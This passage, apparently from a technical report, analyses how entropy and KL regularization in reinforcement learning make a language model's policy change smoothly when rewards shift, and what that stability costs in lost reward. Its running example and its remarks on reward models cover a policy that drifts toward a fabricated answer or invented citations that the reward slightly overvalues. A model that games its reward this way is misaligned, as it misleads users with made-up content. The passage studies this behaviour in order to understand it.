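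Each bonus would need several runs to separate its effect from ordinary variation. If the share of substitution has a standard deviation of 0.2 across identical runs, detecting an average shift of 0.3 would take about eight runs per bonus, or 64 in total. That would be very expensive for a model with 72 billion parameters but is realistic for a small one, as the repeated runs of Mao and colleagues show. Training some models for longer would also help distinguish a gradual response from a jump that the algorithm has not yet completed.

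## How does entropy regularization make the map continuous?

In the experiment just proposed, an exactly optimal policy would switch entirely to substitution given any bonus for it, however small. If the training objective also rewards randomness, the optimal policy responds gradually. Suppose the two styles otherwise earn equal reward and the weight on randomness, called the *temperature*, is 0.1. A bonus of 0.001 for substitution then raises its share from 50% to 50.25%, a bonus of 0.01 to 52.5%, and a bonus of 0.1 to 73.1%. Researchers who run the experiment should therefore leave out the reward for randomness, because with it a gradual response would not be evidence against the theory.

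Rewarding randomness in this way is called *entropy regularization*. Xu proves that it makes the reward-to-policy map Lipschitz continuous, whether or not any actions tie. The earlier proof of the jump doesn't apply because the best policy for the new objective takes every action some of the time, even the inferior ones.

### The softmax policy

The *entropy* of the action probabilities in a state measures how random they are:

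H = −(the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) × log π(a))

Here log is the natural logarithm. The entropy H is 0 when one action has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n actions are equally likely. Entropy regularization adds αH to the reward at every step, where α is the temperature, and maximizes the expected discounted total.

Take a single state in which each action a has a fixed value Q(a). We want the probabilities p that maximize the average value plus αH. Let Z be the sum of exp(Q(a)/α) over all actions, and define a candidate policy π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α)/Z. Rearranging the logarithms gives

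average value under p + αH(p) = α log Z − α × KL(p, π)

The last term is the KL divergence, the average of log(p(a)/π(a)) under p. It is zero if p and π are identical and positive otherwise, so π is the only optimal policy, and it achieves the value α log Z. This *softmax* policy gives tied actions equal probability, and an action that is worse by g is less likely than the best action by a factor of exp(g/α).

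With several steps, the value of reaching a state is now α log Z for that state instead of its highest Q-value. The resulting *soft Q-values* satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the average, over next states s′, of α log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α))

where Σ sums over the actions a′ in s′. This is the soft Bellman equation. The expression that replaces the maximum, called *log-sum-exp*, lies between the highest Q-value and that value plus α log n. For the four answers with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, it equals about 1.11 at α = 0.1. The extra 0.11 is the worth of choosing randomly among A, B and C.

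For γ below 1, the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution, so each reward function has exactly one best policy. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) explains this uniqueness geometrically. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later visits. Total reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so when policies tie for best, it is equally high along a whole edge or face of the set of possible frequencies. The entropy term makes the objective curved, which leaves a single highest point.

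### Proof of the bound

Let two reward functions differ by at most ε, and let D be the largest difference between their soft Q-values.

1. **Soft Q-values.** If no Q-value in a state moves by more than D, each exponential in the sum changes by a factor of at most exp(D/α). The whole sum changes by no more than that factor, so α times its logarithm moves by at most D. The earlier proof for ordinary Q-values needed only this property of the maximum, and the rest of it carries over: D ≤ ε + γD, so D ≤ ε/(1 − γ). The temperature has cancelled out.
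2. **Softmax.** Now move the Q-values in a straight line from the old ones to the new ones. Let v(a) be the total change in the value of action a, and v̄ the average of these changes under the current policy. The probability of a then changes at the rate π(a) × (v(a) − v̄)/α, so an action gains probability only if its value rises by more than the average. Half the sum of the absolute rates is the speed in total variation distance, which equals 1/(2α) times the average distance of v(a) from its mean. Since every v(a) lies between −D and D, that average distance is at most D. The whole move is therefore at most D/(2α).
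3. **Combination.** Substituting the limit on D gives

TV ≤ ε/(2α(1 − γ))

This holds in every state. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the Lipschitz constant is 50, so a reward error of 0.001 can move at most 5 percentage points of probability. Xu states the theorem for several reward models combined with fixed weights, where ε is the largest error in any of them.

The rate formula in step 2 comes from the derivative of softmax, which Nair (2025) analyses in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*. Many papers had used a constant of 1 for softmax. Nair proves that the smallest valid constant is 1/2 when the same norm measures the change in the values and the change in the probabilities. Xu's bound uses the largest change in value and the total variation distance between policies, but its constant of 1/2 can't be reduced either, because when two actions tie and tiny errors push their values in opposite directions,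 the policy moves by almost exactly D/(2α).

Raising every Q-value in a state by the same amount leaves the softmax policy unchanged, so an error changes the policy only if it differs between actions. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026), which concerns games with very many players, uses this fact to tighten the bound for the softmax step. If S is the gap between the largest and smallest change in Q-value, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at most S/(4α).

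### The four answers at different temperatures

The four-answer example involves a single choice, so the bound does not depend on γ and is ε/(2α). The table shows the effect of adding 0.01 to the reward for C, the guess with an invented justification.

| Temperature α | Share of C before | Share of C after | Total variation distance | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 29.9% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
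| 0.1 | 33.3% | 35.6% | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 33.3% | 57.6% | 0.243 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 33.3% | 99.99% | 0.667 | 5 |

The error raises one reward and leaves the others unchanged, so the sharper bound applies. At α = 0.1 it gives 0.025, close to the true distance of 0.023. In the last row, the policy moves almost as far as it would without regularization. The theorem still holds there, but a bound of 5 is useless because the distance can never exceed 1. In a one-step problem, the bound falls below 1 only when the temperature is more than half the reward error.

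Softmax also prevents small errors from making rare answers much more likely, which a bound on total variation can't do by itself. At α = 0.1, the wrong answer D has a probability of about 0.0015%. A total variation distance of 0.05 would allow that to rise to about 5%. With softmax, an error of ε can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(2ε/α), which is 1.22 here, so D's probability can't rise above about 0.0018%.

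Regularization weakens deliberate tie-breakers in the same proportion as errors. At α = 0.1, a designer would need a bonus of about 0.29 to give A a 90% share, whereas any positive bonus would be enough without regularization.

### Complete answers and the KL penalty

Xu's bound has 1 − γ in the denominator, so it is infinite at γ = 1. For text of limited length with a reward only at the end, we can get a finite bound by working backwards through the soft Bellman equation. With γ = 1, the soft Q-value of a token is α times the logarithm of the sum of exp(R(y)/α) over every complete answer y that could follow it. The model therefore writes y with probability proportional to exp(R(y)/α), as if it had picked the whole answer in one step.

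The one-step bound then applies to complete answers, so the distribution over answers moves by at most ε/(2α), however long the answers are. This is much better than a separate guarantee for each token, which weakens as the answer gets longer.

A plain entropy bonus is awkward for text, though, since it favours gibberish as much as readable prose. Developers more often use a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model. For a single choice of a whole answer, the objective is

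average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. The best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)/Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, split the penalty into two parts. It equals an entropy bonus with temperature β plus an extra reward of β × log π_ref(y) for each answer. The softmax formula applied to the combined reward gives the result. An answer that the reference model never writes keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

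An error in R doesn't change the extra reward, so the extra reward cancels when we compare the totals before and after the error, and the bound is ε/(2β). Suppose the reference model gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives A 33.3%, B 16.7% and C 50%, with almost nothing for D. Adding 0.01 to C's reward raises its share to 52.5%, a change of 0.025, which is within the bound of 0.05. The policy keeps the reference model's proportions among tied answers, so the choice of reference affects which of them it favours.

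Xu describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker that favours behaviour close to the base model, but states the continuity theorem for the entropy bonus. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that holds for any reference policy and also covers continuous actions, such as a car's steering angle. If the Q-values move by less than half the temperature, the policy changes in total variation distance by at most about 0.61 times their movement divided by the temperature. This constant is slightly worse than Xu's 0.5.

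All these bounds assume that the reference model and the weight stay fixed. Retraining from a different reference model also changes the extra reward β × log π_ref(y), possibly by a large amount, and the bound for an error in R doesn't limit the effect of that change.

### What happens as the temperature falls to zero

For any fixed reward function, the regularized policy converges as the temperature approaches zero. In the four-answer example with a plain entropy bonus, it converges to choosing A, B and C with equal probability. Müller and Cayci prove that for any finite problem with many steps, the limit is the optimal policy closest to the reference. They measure closeness by the KL divergence in each state, weighted by how often the policy visits that state.

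The limit policy doesn't always divide probability evenly among the optimal actions in each state, even if the reference policy does. Jhaveri and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. In one state both actions are optimal, yet the limit policy always takes the same one, because that action leads to more chances to choose randomly later.

The limit therefore gives a well-defined policy for every reward. But a vanishingly small entropy bonus can't provide both optimality and continuity, because the limit policy takes only optimal actions and so must still jump at ties.

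How can a family of continuous maps have a limit that jumps? Leaving aside the tiny share of D, an error of ε in C's reward gives C a share that depends only on the ratio of ε to α:

share of C = exp(ε/α)/(exp(ε/α) + 2)

If we hold α fixed and shrink ε, the ratio goes to zero and the share returns to one third. If we hold ε fixed and shrink α, the ratio grows without limit and the share goes to 1. The Lipschitz constant, 1/(2α) in this example, also grows without limit. So if a developer gradually removes the entropy bonus during training, the policy that is optimal at the end can still jump when rewards change slightly, even though the map was continuous at every earlier temperature.

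Jhaveri and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the *temperature decoupling gambit*. It computes the soft Q-values at one temperature and applies softmax at a higher one, and the ratio of the higher to the lower grows as both go to zero. In the limit, the policy follows the reference model's proportions among the optimal actions in each state, so a uniform reference divides probability evenly among them. This makes the final policy easier to predict for a given reward, but because that policy is optimal, it still jumps at a tie.

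### A softmax policy as an average of hard choices

We also get a softmax policy by averaging many policies that each pick a single best action from noisy values. Each policy adds independent noise αG(a) to the value of every action a and chooses the action with the highest total. If G follows the *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.28, the chance of choosing a is exactly its softmax probability.

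The proof rewrites the choice as a comparison of exponential waiting times. We can produce the Gumbel noise G(a) for each action by independently drawing a waiting time E(a) from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and setting G(a) = −log E(a). The action with the highest Q(a) + αG(a) is then the one with the smallest E(a) × exp(−Q(a)/α), which is also an exponential waiting time, with rate exp(Q(a)/α). Because these waiting times are independent, the probability that action a has the shortest one is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

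Suppose 300 developers each train a model without regularization, using checkers whose errors are independent Gumbel noise with α = 0.1, a standard deviation of about 0.13. Roughly 100 of the models will always answer A, 100 will always answer B and 100 will always answer C. A single regularized model trained on the exact reward at temperature α = 0.1 will give each answer about a third of the time.

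The regularized model still produces invented justifications, but the variation that occurred between models now occurs within one model, which helps with testing. If a developer samples twenty answers from the regularized model, there is a 99.97% chance that at least one is C, and slightly altering the reward would leave the frequency of C about the same. A developer who happened to get an unregularized model that always answers A would see no sign of C.

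The equivalence depends on the errors being independent from one run to the next. If the same flaw in the checker favours C every time, all 300 unregularized models may answer C, and the regularized model leans towards C by an amount that depends on the size of the flaw relative to α.

### The best policy against an adversary

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that maximizing a regularized objective is equivalent to playing a game against an imagined adversary. The adversary replaces the reward r with another reward r′ to make the best achievable total as low as possible, but incurs a penalty for departing from r. With an entropy bonus, the penalty depends on the average of exp((r − r′)/α) over the actions, so it is small for small reductions and extremely large for large ones. The regularized policy is optimal for the reward the adversary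 chooses.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which changes the adversary can make in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. With a KL penalty of weight β, a modified reward is allowed if, in each state,

the average, under π_ref, of exp((r(a) − r′(a))/β) ≤ 1

For any reward that meets this condition, the policy earns at least the value of its regularized objective under the original reward. The worst allowed change lowers the reward of each action by β × log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), so it raises the reward of actions the policy takes less often than the reference does.

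In the four-answer example with β = 0.1 and a reference that gives each answer 25%, the worst change lowers the rewards of A, B and C from 1 to 0.971 and raises the reward of D from 0 to 0.971. Husain and colleagues prove that the regularized policy is optimal for the adversary's reward, but here every other policy is too, because all four answers are worth the same. The regularized policy differs from the others because it guarantees a score of at least 0.971 under any allowed change. A policy that always answers A guarantees only 0.861, since an adversary who knows the policy can concentrate the reduction on A.

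The adversary may lower one answer's reward only by raising others, so the set of allowed changes excludes lowering C's reward by 0.01 and leaving the others unchanged. The regularized policy would lose only 0.003 from that change and would still do better than 0.971, but the condition doesn't establish this.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) reach a related result in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, an early version of which appeared in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019). They show that the entropy-regularized objective equals a policy's worst-case reward over a set of similar reward functions. The set depends on the policy, so the worst-case function can differ most from the original in the states the policy visits. They also apply the idea to changes in the environment. They trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an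 obstacle in the way. The policy trained without an entropy bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the regularized policy used many routes and often got around it. In both their analysis and their experiments, they found robustness only with fairly large entropy weights.

Eysenbach and Levine add that the policy is not robust to the reward it was trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues trace this apparent paradox to the use of entropy instead of a divergence. In the four-answer example, the entropy-regularized objective is 1.11 because it includes the entropy bonus as well as the reward. The policy earns only 1 under the original reward, so that reward can't belong to a set of rewards under which the policy always earns at least 1.11. A KL penalty with an even reference gives the same policy but lowers the objective by α log 4, to 0.971. The original reward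 is then in the set, and stronger regularization makes the set larger.

These guarantees apply when a fixed policy is scored with a different reward, whereas Xu's theorem applies to retraining. If a developer alters the reward slightly and finds the new regularized optimum, the new policy behaves nearly as the old one did. Robustness in the score doesn't imply that retraining will preserve behaviour. It also hardly needs regularization when errors are small, because a reward error of at most ε changes the average reward of any fixed one-step policy by at most ε. Neither guarantee helps much when the reward omits something large. If the designer wanted to subtract 0.5 for C's invented justification, that change is far outside the adversary's set at β = 0.1, and Xu's bound for it is 2.5.

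### Earlier uses of smoothing

Researchers used the same fix long before language models, mostly in problems where the policy affects the values that determine it. Suppose drivers choose between two roads each morning, and the delay on a road equals the share of drivers who used it the day before. If 60% took the first road yesterday, everyone takes the second today and the first tomorrow, and the traffic never settles. If drivers instead choose by softmax at a temperature of 1, the share on the first road goes from 60% to 45%, then 52.5%, then 48.8%, and approaches 50%. At a temperature of 0.1, the map is still continuous, but the traffic eventually swings between almost 0% and almost 100%. Continuity therefore isn't enough to guarantee that the traffic settles. The Lipschitz constant of the whole loop also has to be below 1, which in this example requires a temperature above 0.5.

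A *mean-field game* is a general version of this problem, with so many players that each one responds only to the distribution of all the others. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that soft Q-values change by at most a constant times the change in that distribution, and that the same constant works for all temperatures above some minimum. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* goes from soft Q-values to softmax, as Xu's proof does. The temperature enters only at the softmax step, and the factor it introduces there also appears in the temperature threshold in the final result.

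Theodore Perkins and Doina Precup had applied the idea to a single learner in 2002. An algorithm that alternates between estimating values and switching to the actions that look best can cycle forever when its estimates are only approximate. They proved that it converges if the policy is a Lipschitz function of the estimated values with a small enough constant. In 2023, Debmalya Mandal, Stelios Triantafyllou and Goran Radanovic studied *performative* reinforcement learning, in which using a policy changes the rewards and the environment. They showed that, under suitable conditions, repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the objective includes a strong enough regularizer. Their regularizer was quadratic instead of entropic, but it also gives a unique optimum that changes gradually.

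*Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the entropy bonus should be when rewards or environments keep changing during training. In each round, its upper limit on lost performance is the sum of two terms, one proportional to how far the best policy has moved divided by the entropy weight, and the other proportional to the weight itself. The sum is smallest when the weight grows with the square root of the movement, so four times as much movement calls for twice the weight. In the proof, the size of the learning steps rises in proportion to the entropy weight, and the larger steps are what let the learner keep up. The experiments are better evidence for entropy itself, because they changed only the entropy weight in the learning algorithms. Across 12 tasks and four kinds of change, adjusting that weight reduced the performance lost to drift and sped up recovery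 after sudden changes.

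## What does the added stability cost?

A regularized policy sometimes takes inferior actions, so it earns less reward than an optimal policy. Raising the temperature makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the reward, but it also makes the policy take inferior actions more often.

### The most that regularization can cost

Let π* be a policy that is optimal without regularization and π_α the best policy at temperature α. For any policy, J is the expected total discounted reward and H is the expected total discounted entropy.

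1. Since π_α maximizes J + αH, it does at least as well on that sum as π*: J(π_α) + αH(π_α) ≥ J(π*) + αH(π*).
2. Rearranging gives a limit on the lost reward: J(π*) − J(π_α) ≤ α × (H(π_α) − H(π*)).
3. With n actions, the entropy in any state lies between 0 and log n, so the discounted total is at most log n/(1 − γ). The loss is therefore at most

α log n/(1 − γ)

*A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) gives a limit proportional to α for many kinds of bonus, not only entropy.

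The Lipschitz constant from Xu's theorem was 1/(2α(1 − γ)). If we multiply it by the limit on the loss, the temperature cancels:

1/(2α(1 − γ)) × α log n/(1 − γ) = log n/(2(1 − γ)²)

Halving the upper limit on sensitivity therefore doubles the upper limit on lost reward, but the actual loss can behave quite differently. In the four-answer example, D earns 1 less than the other three answers, which are equally good, so the lost reward equals the probability of choosing D.

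| Temperature α | Lipschitz constant | Limit on the loss | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.0015% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.28 | 0.22% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 10.9% |

Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the actual loss by almost 150, but the loss remains tiny. It becomes noticeable when the designer has to guard against larger reward errors. To guarantee that a reward error of 0.1 shifts at most 5 percentage points of probability, α has to be 1, and the model then gives the wrong answer about one time in nine.

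For complete texts, the limit on lost reward is useless with a plain entropy bonus. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 texts of 200 tokens, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 2,300. At α = 0.1, the limit is therefore about 230, although no answer can earn more than 1.

A KL penalty avoids this problem. Müller and Cayci state the limit in a form that covers it: the loss is at most the weight β times the KL divergence from the reference model to the nearest optimal policy. For a single choice of a whole answer, that policy keeps the reference model's proportions among the best answers and drops all others. If the reference model gives a best answer with probability p, the divergence is log(1/p), so the loss is at most

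β log(1/p)

The limit now depends only on how often the reference model already succeeds, not on the number of possible texts. With β = 0.1, the limit is 0.07 if the model succeeds half the time and 0.69 if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Multiplying the limit by the Lipschitz constant 1/(2β) again cancels β and leaves log(1/p)/2, where p is the reference model's success rate.

### Could a cleverer rule avoid the trade?

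Softmax is only one way to turn values into probabilities. Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Approximation*, asked how smooth any such rule can be if its average loss is at most δ, whatever the values of the options. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of the summed absolute change in the probabilities (twice the total variation distance) to the largest change in any value. For d options, they proved that this constant must be at least of order log(d)/δ.

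An example with two options shows where the 1/δ comes from. Suppose the options are worth 4δ and 0. To lose at most δ on average, the rule must choose the better one at least 75% of the time. If the values are swapped, it can choose that same option at most 25% of the time. Each value has changed by only 4δ, but the probability of choosing that option has fallen by at least 50 percentage points. The smaller δ is, the smaller the change in values that forces this shift.

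The logarithm comes from combining choices. Suppose each option consists of a method and a format, and its value is the sum of theirs. Two methods and two formats make four options. Any rule for choosing among the four also determines how often each method and each format is picked, and neither the choice of method nor the choice of format can be more sensitive to the values than the whole rule. Each choice must therefore lose something for some values, and Epasto and colleagues use an argument from game theory to show that the two losses can occur together and sum. So at a given smoothness, the unavoidable loss doubles each time the number of options is squared, as from 2 to 4, 4 to 16 and 16 to 256, which means it grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

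Softmax achieves this best possible rate up to a constant factor. It needs a temperature of δ/log d to keep the average loss below δ for any values, and its Lipschitz constant for the summed change is then at most log(d)/δ. A different rule might improve the constant factor, but no rule can be both nearly optimal and insensitive to small changes in the values.

However, a different rule can change which mistakes occur. Softmax gives every option some probability, including terrible ones. Epasto and colleagues constructed a *piecewise-linear* rule that never picks an option whose value is more than δ below the best. With two options, the better one's probability rises linearly from 50% at a tie to 100% when its lead reaches δ. With more options, the rule sorts them by value and applies a similar linear formula to those within δ of the best.

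In the four-answer example with δ = 0.9, the piecewise-linear rule picks A, B and C a third of the time each and never picks D. Adding an error of 0.01 to C's reward raises C's share by 0.74 percentage points. A softmax policy needs a temperature of about 0.3 to respond as weakly to the same error, and it then picks D, the wrong answer, 1.2% of the time. The piecewise-linear rule does better here because no answer has a value between 0 and 1. It would sometimes pick an answer worth 0.2.

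When an error affects only one option, the summed change in the rule's probabilities is at most 4/δ times the error, however many options there are. For softmax with the same guarantee on average loss, the corresponding constant still grows with log d.

But the piecewise-linear rule lacks softmax's protection against small errors making rare options many times more likely. A small error can raise an option's probability from zero to a small positive number, which is an infinite relative increase. Epasto and colleagues prove that any rule has this weakness if it never picks an option more than δ below the best.

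It is also hard to see how a developer would train a language model to follow the piecewise-linear rule. Nobody can sort all possible answers to a prompt by value, and no bonus for randomness would produce the rule. If a policy maximizes average value plus a fixed bonus that depends only on its probabilities, then for any two options A and B, a small increase in B's value must lower A's probability by as much as the same increase in A's value would lower B's. The piecewise-linear rule violates this. With three options within δ of each other, raising the second-best value by a small amount x lowers the best option's probability by x/(2δ), but raising the best value by x lowers the second-best option's probability by only x/(3δ).

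*Sparsemax*, an older rule, does come from a bonus (a quadratic one) and also gives bad options zero probability. But Epasto and colleagues show that its sensitivity can grow in proportion to the number of options rather than to the logarithm of that number.

### When the loss is far below the limit

The limit α log n/(1 − γ) does not depend on the action gap. Because softmax probabilities depend exponentially on the values, the loss in a one-step problem shrinks exponentially as the gap grows relative to the temperature. This is why D almost vanishes at α = 0.1.

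Müller and Cayci prove that the same holds for problems with many steps. They follow the regularized policy as the temperature α falls, treating t = 1/α as time. Each action's probability changes at a rate equal to that probability times the action's advantage, measured in reward alone. Once the policy is nearly optimal, an action that is worse than the best by g has an advantage of about −g, so its probability decays roughly like exp(−gt), or exp(−g/α). The smallest g among the inferior actions sets the rate at which the total loss decays. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so the loss can't shrink faster, apart from factors that change much more slowly.

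Those slower factors can still matter at moderate temperatures. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, every state has two actions, one action is better than the other by at least 1, and γ is 0.9. At α = 0.1, the exponential formula gives a limit larger than any possible loss, so the linear limit of 0.69 is more useful. At α = 0.02, the linear limit is still 0.14, but the exponential limit is below a millionth.

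Regularization reduces expected reward most when the gap between the options' values is about as large as the temperature. With two options, the expected loss is greatest at a gap of about 1.28α, where the policy picks the worse option 22% of the time and loses 0.28α on average. For α = 0.1, that means a gap of 0.128 and an average loss of 0.028. The expected loss is smaller at much smaller gaps because each mistake loses little reward, though mistakes are frequent, and at much larger gaps because mistakes are very rare.

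Learned reward models often produce reward gaps of this size. Xu warns that a softmax policy may produce fabricated content whose reward is nearly as high as the best answer's. If an answer with an invented citation earns 0.95 and an honest one earns 1, the fabricated answer is 61% as likely as the honest one at α = 0.1. Xu also expects a "blurring" of style, with less decisive or distinctive text, because the policy spreads its probability over many answers.

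An exact 0/1 check is a more favourable case, because every wrong answer scores a full point below a correct one. With a KL penalty, the ratio of wrong answers to correct ones is the reference model's ratio times exp(−1/β), which is about 1/22,000 at β = 0.1. The table shows the effect for prompts of different difficulty.

| Reference model's success rate | Wrong answers after optimal training, β = 0.1 |
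|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82% |

The penalty barely lowers the reward on prompts that the reference model can sometimes solve, but removes almost all of it on prompts that the reference model practically never solves. Reducing β to 0.05 would cut the last figure to about 0.02%, but would double the Lipschitz constant. These figures assume a perfectly optimized policy, and actual training may never find an answer that the model writes once in 100,000 attempts.

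### When success needs precision

Some tasks leave little room for randomness because they require exactly the right action at a critical moment. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, compared two common algorithms on six simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. Soft actor-critic (SAC) includes an entropy bonus, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) ran without one.

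SAC did worse on three tasks with realistic, complex dynamics: keeping a fast vehicle on a path, flying a four-rotor drone along a track, and making a four-legged robot walk. The drone task is the clearest example. SAC learned a simplified version in which the policy controlled only thrust and pitch. When the policy had to set all four rotor speeds, SAC failed but PPO succeeded.

SAC did better on the other three tasks, which were balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. In the wall task, PPO learned to move straight towards the goal and got stuck at the wall, while the entropy bonus led SAC to try other routes. An entropy bonus can therefore help an algorithm find a good policy, even though the policy that is optimal with the bonus earns less reward.

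Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to soft Q-values, which count future randomness as part of an action's value. After a serious mistake, nothing the policy does makes much difference, so it can act randomly and collect the entropy bonus. On the correct path, it must act precisely and collects little of the bonus. The bonus can therefore give the mistake a higher soft Q-value than the correct action.

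They illustrate this with a small example where each action is a number between −1 and 1. At the start, a negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action within 0.1 of zero earns 1 and any other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best plan is to enter the good state and then choose a number within 0.1 of zero.

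The entropy of choosing evenly from an interval is the logarithm of the interval's width. In the good state, the policy must stay within an interval of width 0.2, so at a temperature of 1 the soft value is 1 + log 0.2, or about −0.61. In the bad state, the policy can use the whole interval of width 2, so the soft value is −1 + log 2, or about −0.31. The bad state therefore has the higher soft value, and an exact softmax policy enters it 57% of the time. SAC did worse, with almost every run ending with a reward of −1, because it represents the policy as a single bell-shaped curve, which settled in the middle of the bad half. PPO learned to enter the good state.

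The formula for the KL penalty also describes this kind of loss, with an even choice among all actions in place of the reference model. If only a fraction p of actions is good enough, the need for precision causes a loss of up to α log(1/p) at each step. If each of the drone's four rotor speeds had to lie within a particular tenth of its range, p would be 1 in 10,000. At the temperature of 0.2 that Zhang and colleagues used in the control tasks, a precise policy would then lose about 1.8 in entropy bonus at every step. The log n limit doesn't apply to continuous actions, because their number is infinite and the entropy of a very precise policy has no lower limit.

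SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides the entropy bonus, so comparing them doesn't prove that the bonus caused the failures, but two further tests support that explanation. At a critical moment in the vehicle task, the soft Q-values were higher for steering further off the path, while ordinary Q-values learned from the same data were higher for braking and steering back. Zhang and colleagues then modified SAC to use ordinary Q-values wherever the two kinds differed greatly, and its performance improved on both the vehicle and drone tasks. Automatically adjusting a single temperature for all states helped in some of the difficult tasks, but SAC still didn't surpass PPO in them.

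A similar trap can arise in text generation. Suppose a model can open its answer in two ways, which the reference model uses equally often. The first opening can lead to a full proof with reward 1, but the reference model completes the proof only once in a thousand attempts and otherwise gets 0. The second always leads to a vague answer with reward 0.5. At β = 0.1, the soft value of the first opening is 0.1 × log(0.001 × exp(10) + 0.999), or about 0.31. This is less than 0.5, so the best regularized policy chooses the vague answer 87% of the time. Without the penalty, an optimal policy would always write the proof.

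### Randomness between queries and between models

A regularized model may give a different answer each time someone asks the same question. An unregularized model that always picks one best answer will repeat it, but retraining with a slightly different reward may change that answer for everyone.

Whether variation between queries is worse than variation between model versions depends on the use. Two patients who describe the same symptoms to a medical assistant should get the same advice, so variation between queries is a fault in itself. A company that has tested a model and built a product on it may care more about whether the next version behaves the same way. Finding a deterministic model's answer to a prompt takes one query, while measuring C's share in the four-answer example at α = 0.1 to within 5 percentage points takes about 340 samples. That measurement remains useful after retraining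 with a slightly different reward, though, because the share hardly changes.

A developer can reuse the same random numbers to reduce the variation between queries without bringing back the jump. Suppose each of 1,000 users has a fixed draw of the Gumbel noise described earlier, and the model gives each user the answer with the highest sum of reward and noise. Each user then gets the same answer on every query. When C's reward rises by 0.01, the only users who switch to C are those for whom it was within 0.01 of the highest sum, about 23 of the 1,000. Different users still get different answers, so this wouldn't help the two patients.

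### Greedy decoding

Many developers instead remove the randomness at deployment with *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely next token. This brings back the jump at ties, even if training used a high temperature. The most likely token has the highest score, so greedy decoding again picks a single best action.

Suppose greedy decoding picks the most likely complete answer. In the four-answer example at α = 0.1, A, B and C are equally likely, and the tie-breaking rule might choose A. After an error of 0.01 in C's favour, greedy decoding always gives C. Regularization limits the change in probabilities to 2.3 percentage points, but greedy decoding turns that into a complete switch from A to C. Picking the most common of many sampled answers would have the same effect.

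The switch can happen only where the two most likely tokens have similar probabilities. With γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, an error of 0.01 at α = 0.1 changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a factor of at most 1.22, so greedy decoding keeps its choice wherever the top token is more than 1.22 times as likely as the runner-up. Where the gap is smaller, the choice can switch, and a switch early in an answer can change all the text after it.

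Developers can also lower the sampling temperature without switching to greedy decoding. Sampling at temperature T divides the logarithms of the token probabilities by T, so a policy trained at temperature α behaves at each token like a softmax with temperature αT. At T = 0.5, the guaranteed limit on how far an error can move the next-token probabilities doubles, and as T approaches zero, the limit grows without bound.

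In return, greedy decoding can recover reward lost to regularization. At α = 1, the regularized policy in the four-answer example gives the wrong answer D 10.9% of the time, while greedy decoding never does. But greedy decoding can't correct a misleading soft Q-value. In the small example of Zhang and colleagues, the actions with the highest soft Q-values lead to the bad state, so greedy decoding would enter it every time.

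## Which of several equally rewarded behaviours does training end up choosing?

In the four-answer example, a model earns full reward by giving A, B or C, or any mixture of the three. Which mixture a developer gets depends on the starting model, the training algorithm, chance and the regularizer. Suppose the model initially gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the rewards are again 1, 1, 1 and 0.

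### Gradient ascent without regularization

A softmax policy stores a score z for each answer and makes the answer's probability π proportional to exp(z). *Gradient ascent* changes each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward r̄. Working out the derivative gives

rate of change of z(i) = π(i) × (r(i) − r̄)

The logarithm of the ratio π(i)/π(j) is z(i) − z(j). If answers i and j both earn r, then

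rate of change of log(π(i)/π(j)) = (π(i) − π(j)) × (r − r̄)

As long as the model gives some wrong answers, r̄ is below 1, and the likelier of two correct answers becomes even more likely relative to the other. The table shows this process for the four answers, with exact gradients and no sampling noise.

| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| D has fallen to 1% | 19% | 74% | 6% | 1% |
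| D has fallen to 0.1% | 9% | 88% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Training ends up favouring B only because B started with a higher probability. The factor r − r̄ equals D's probability here, so the process slows as wrong answers become rarer. The last row takes more than eight times as much training as the row above it.

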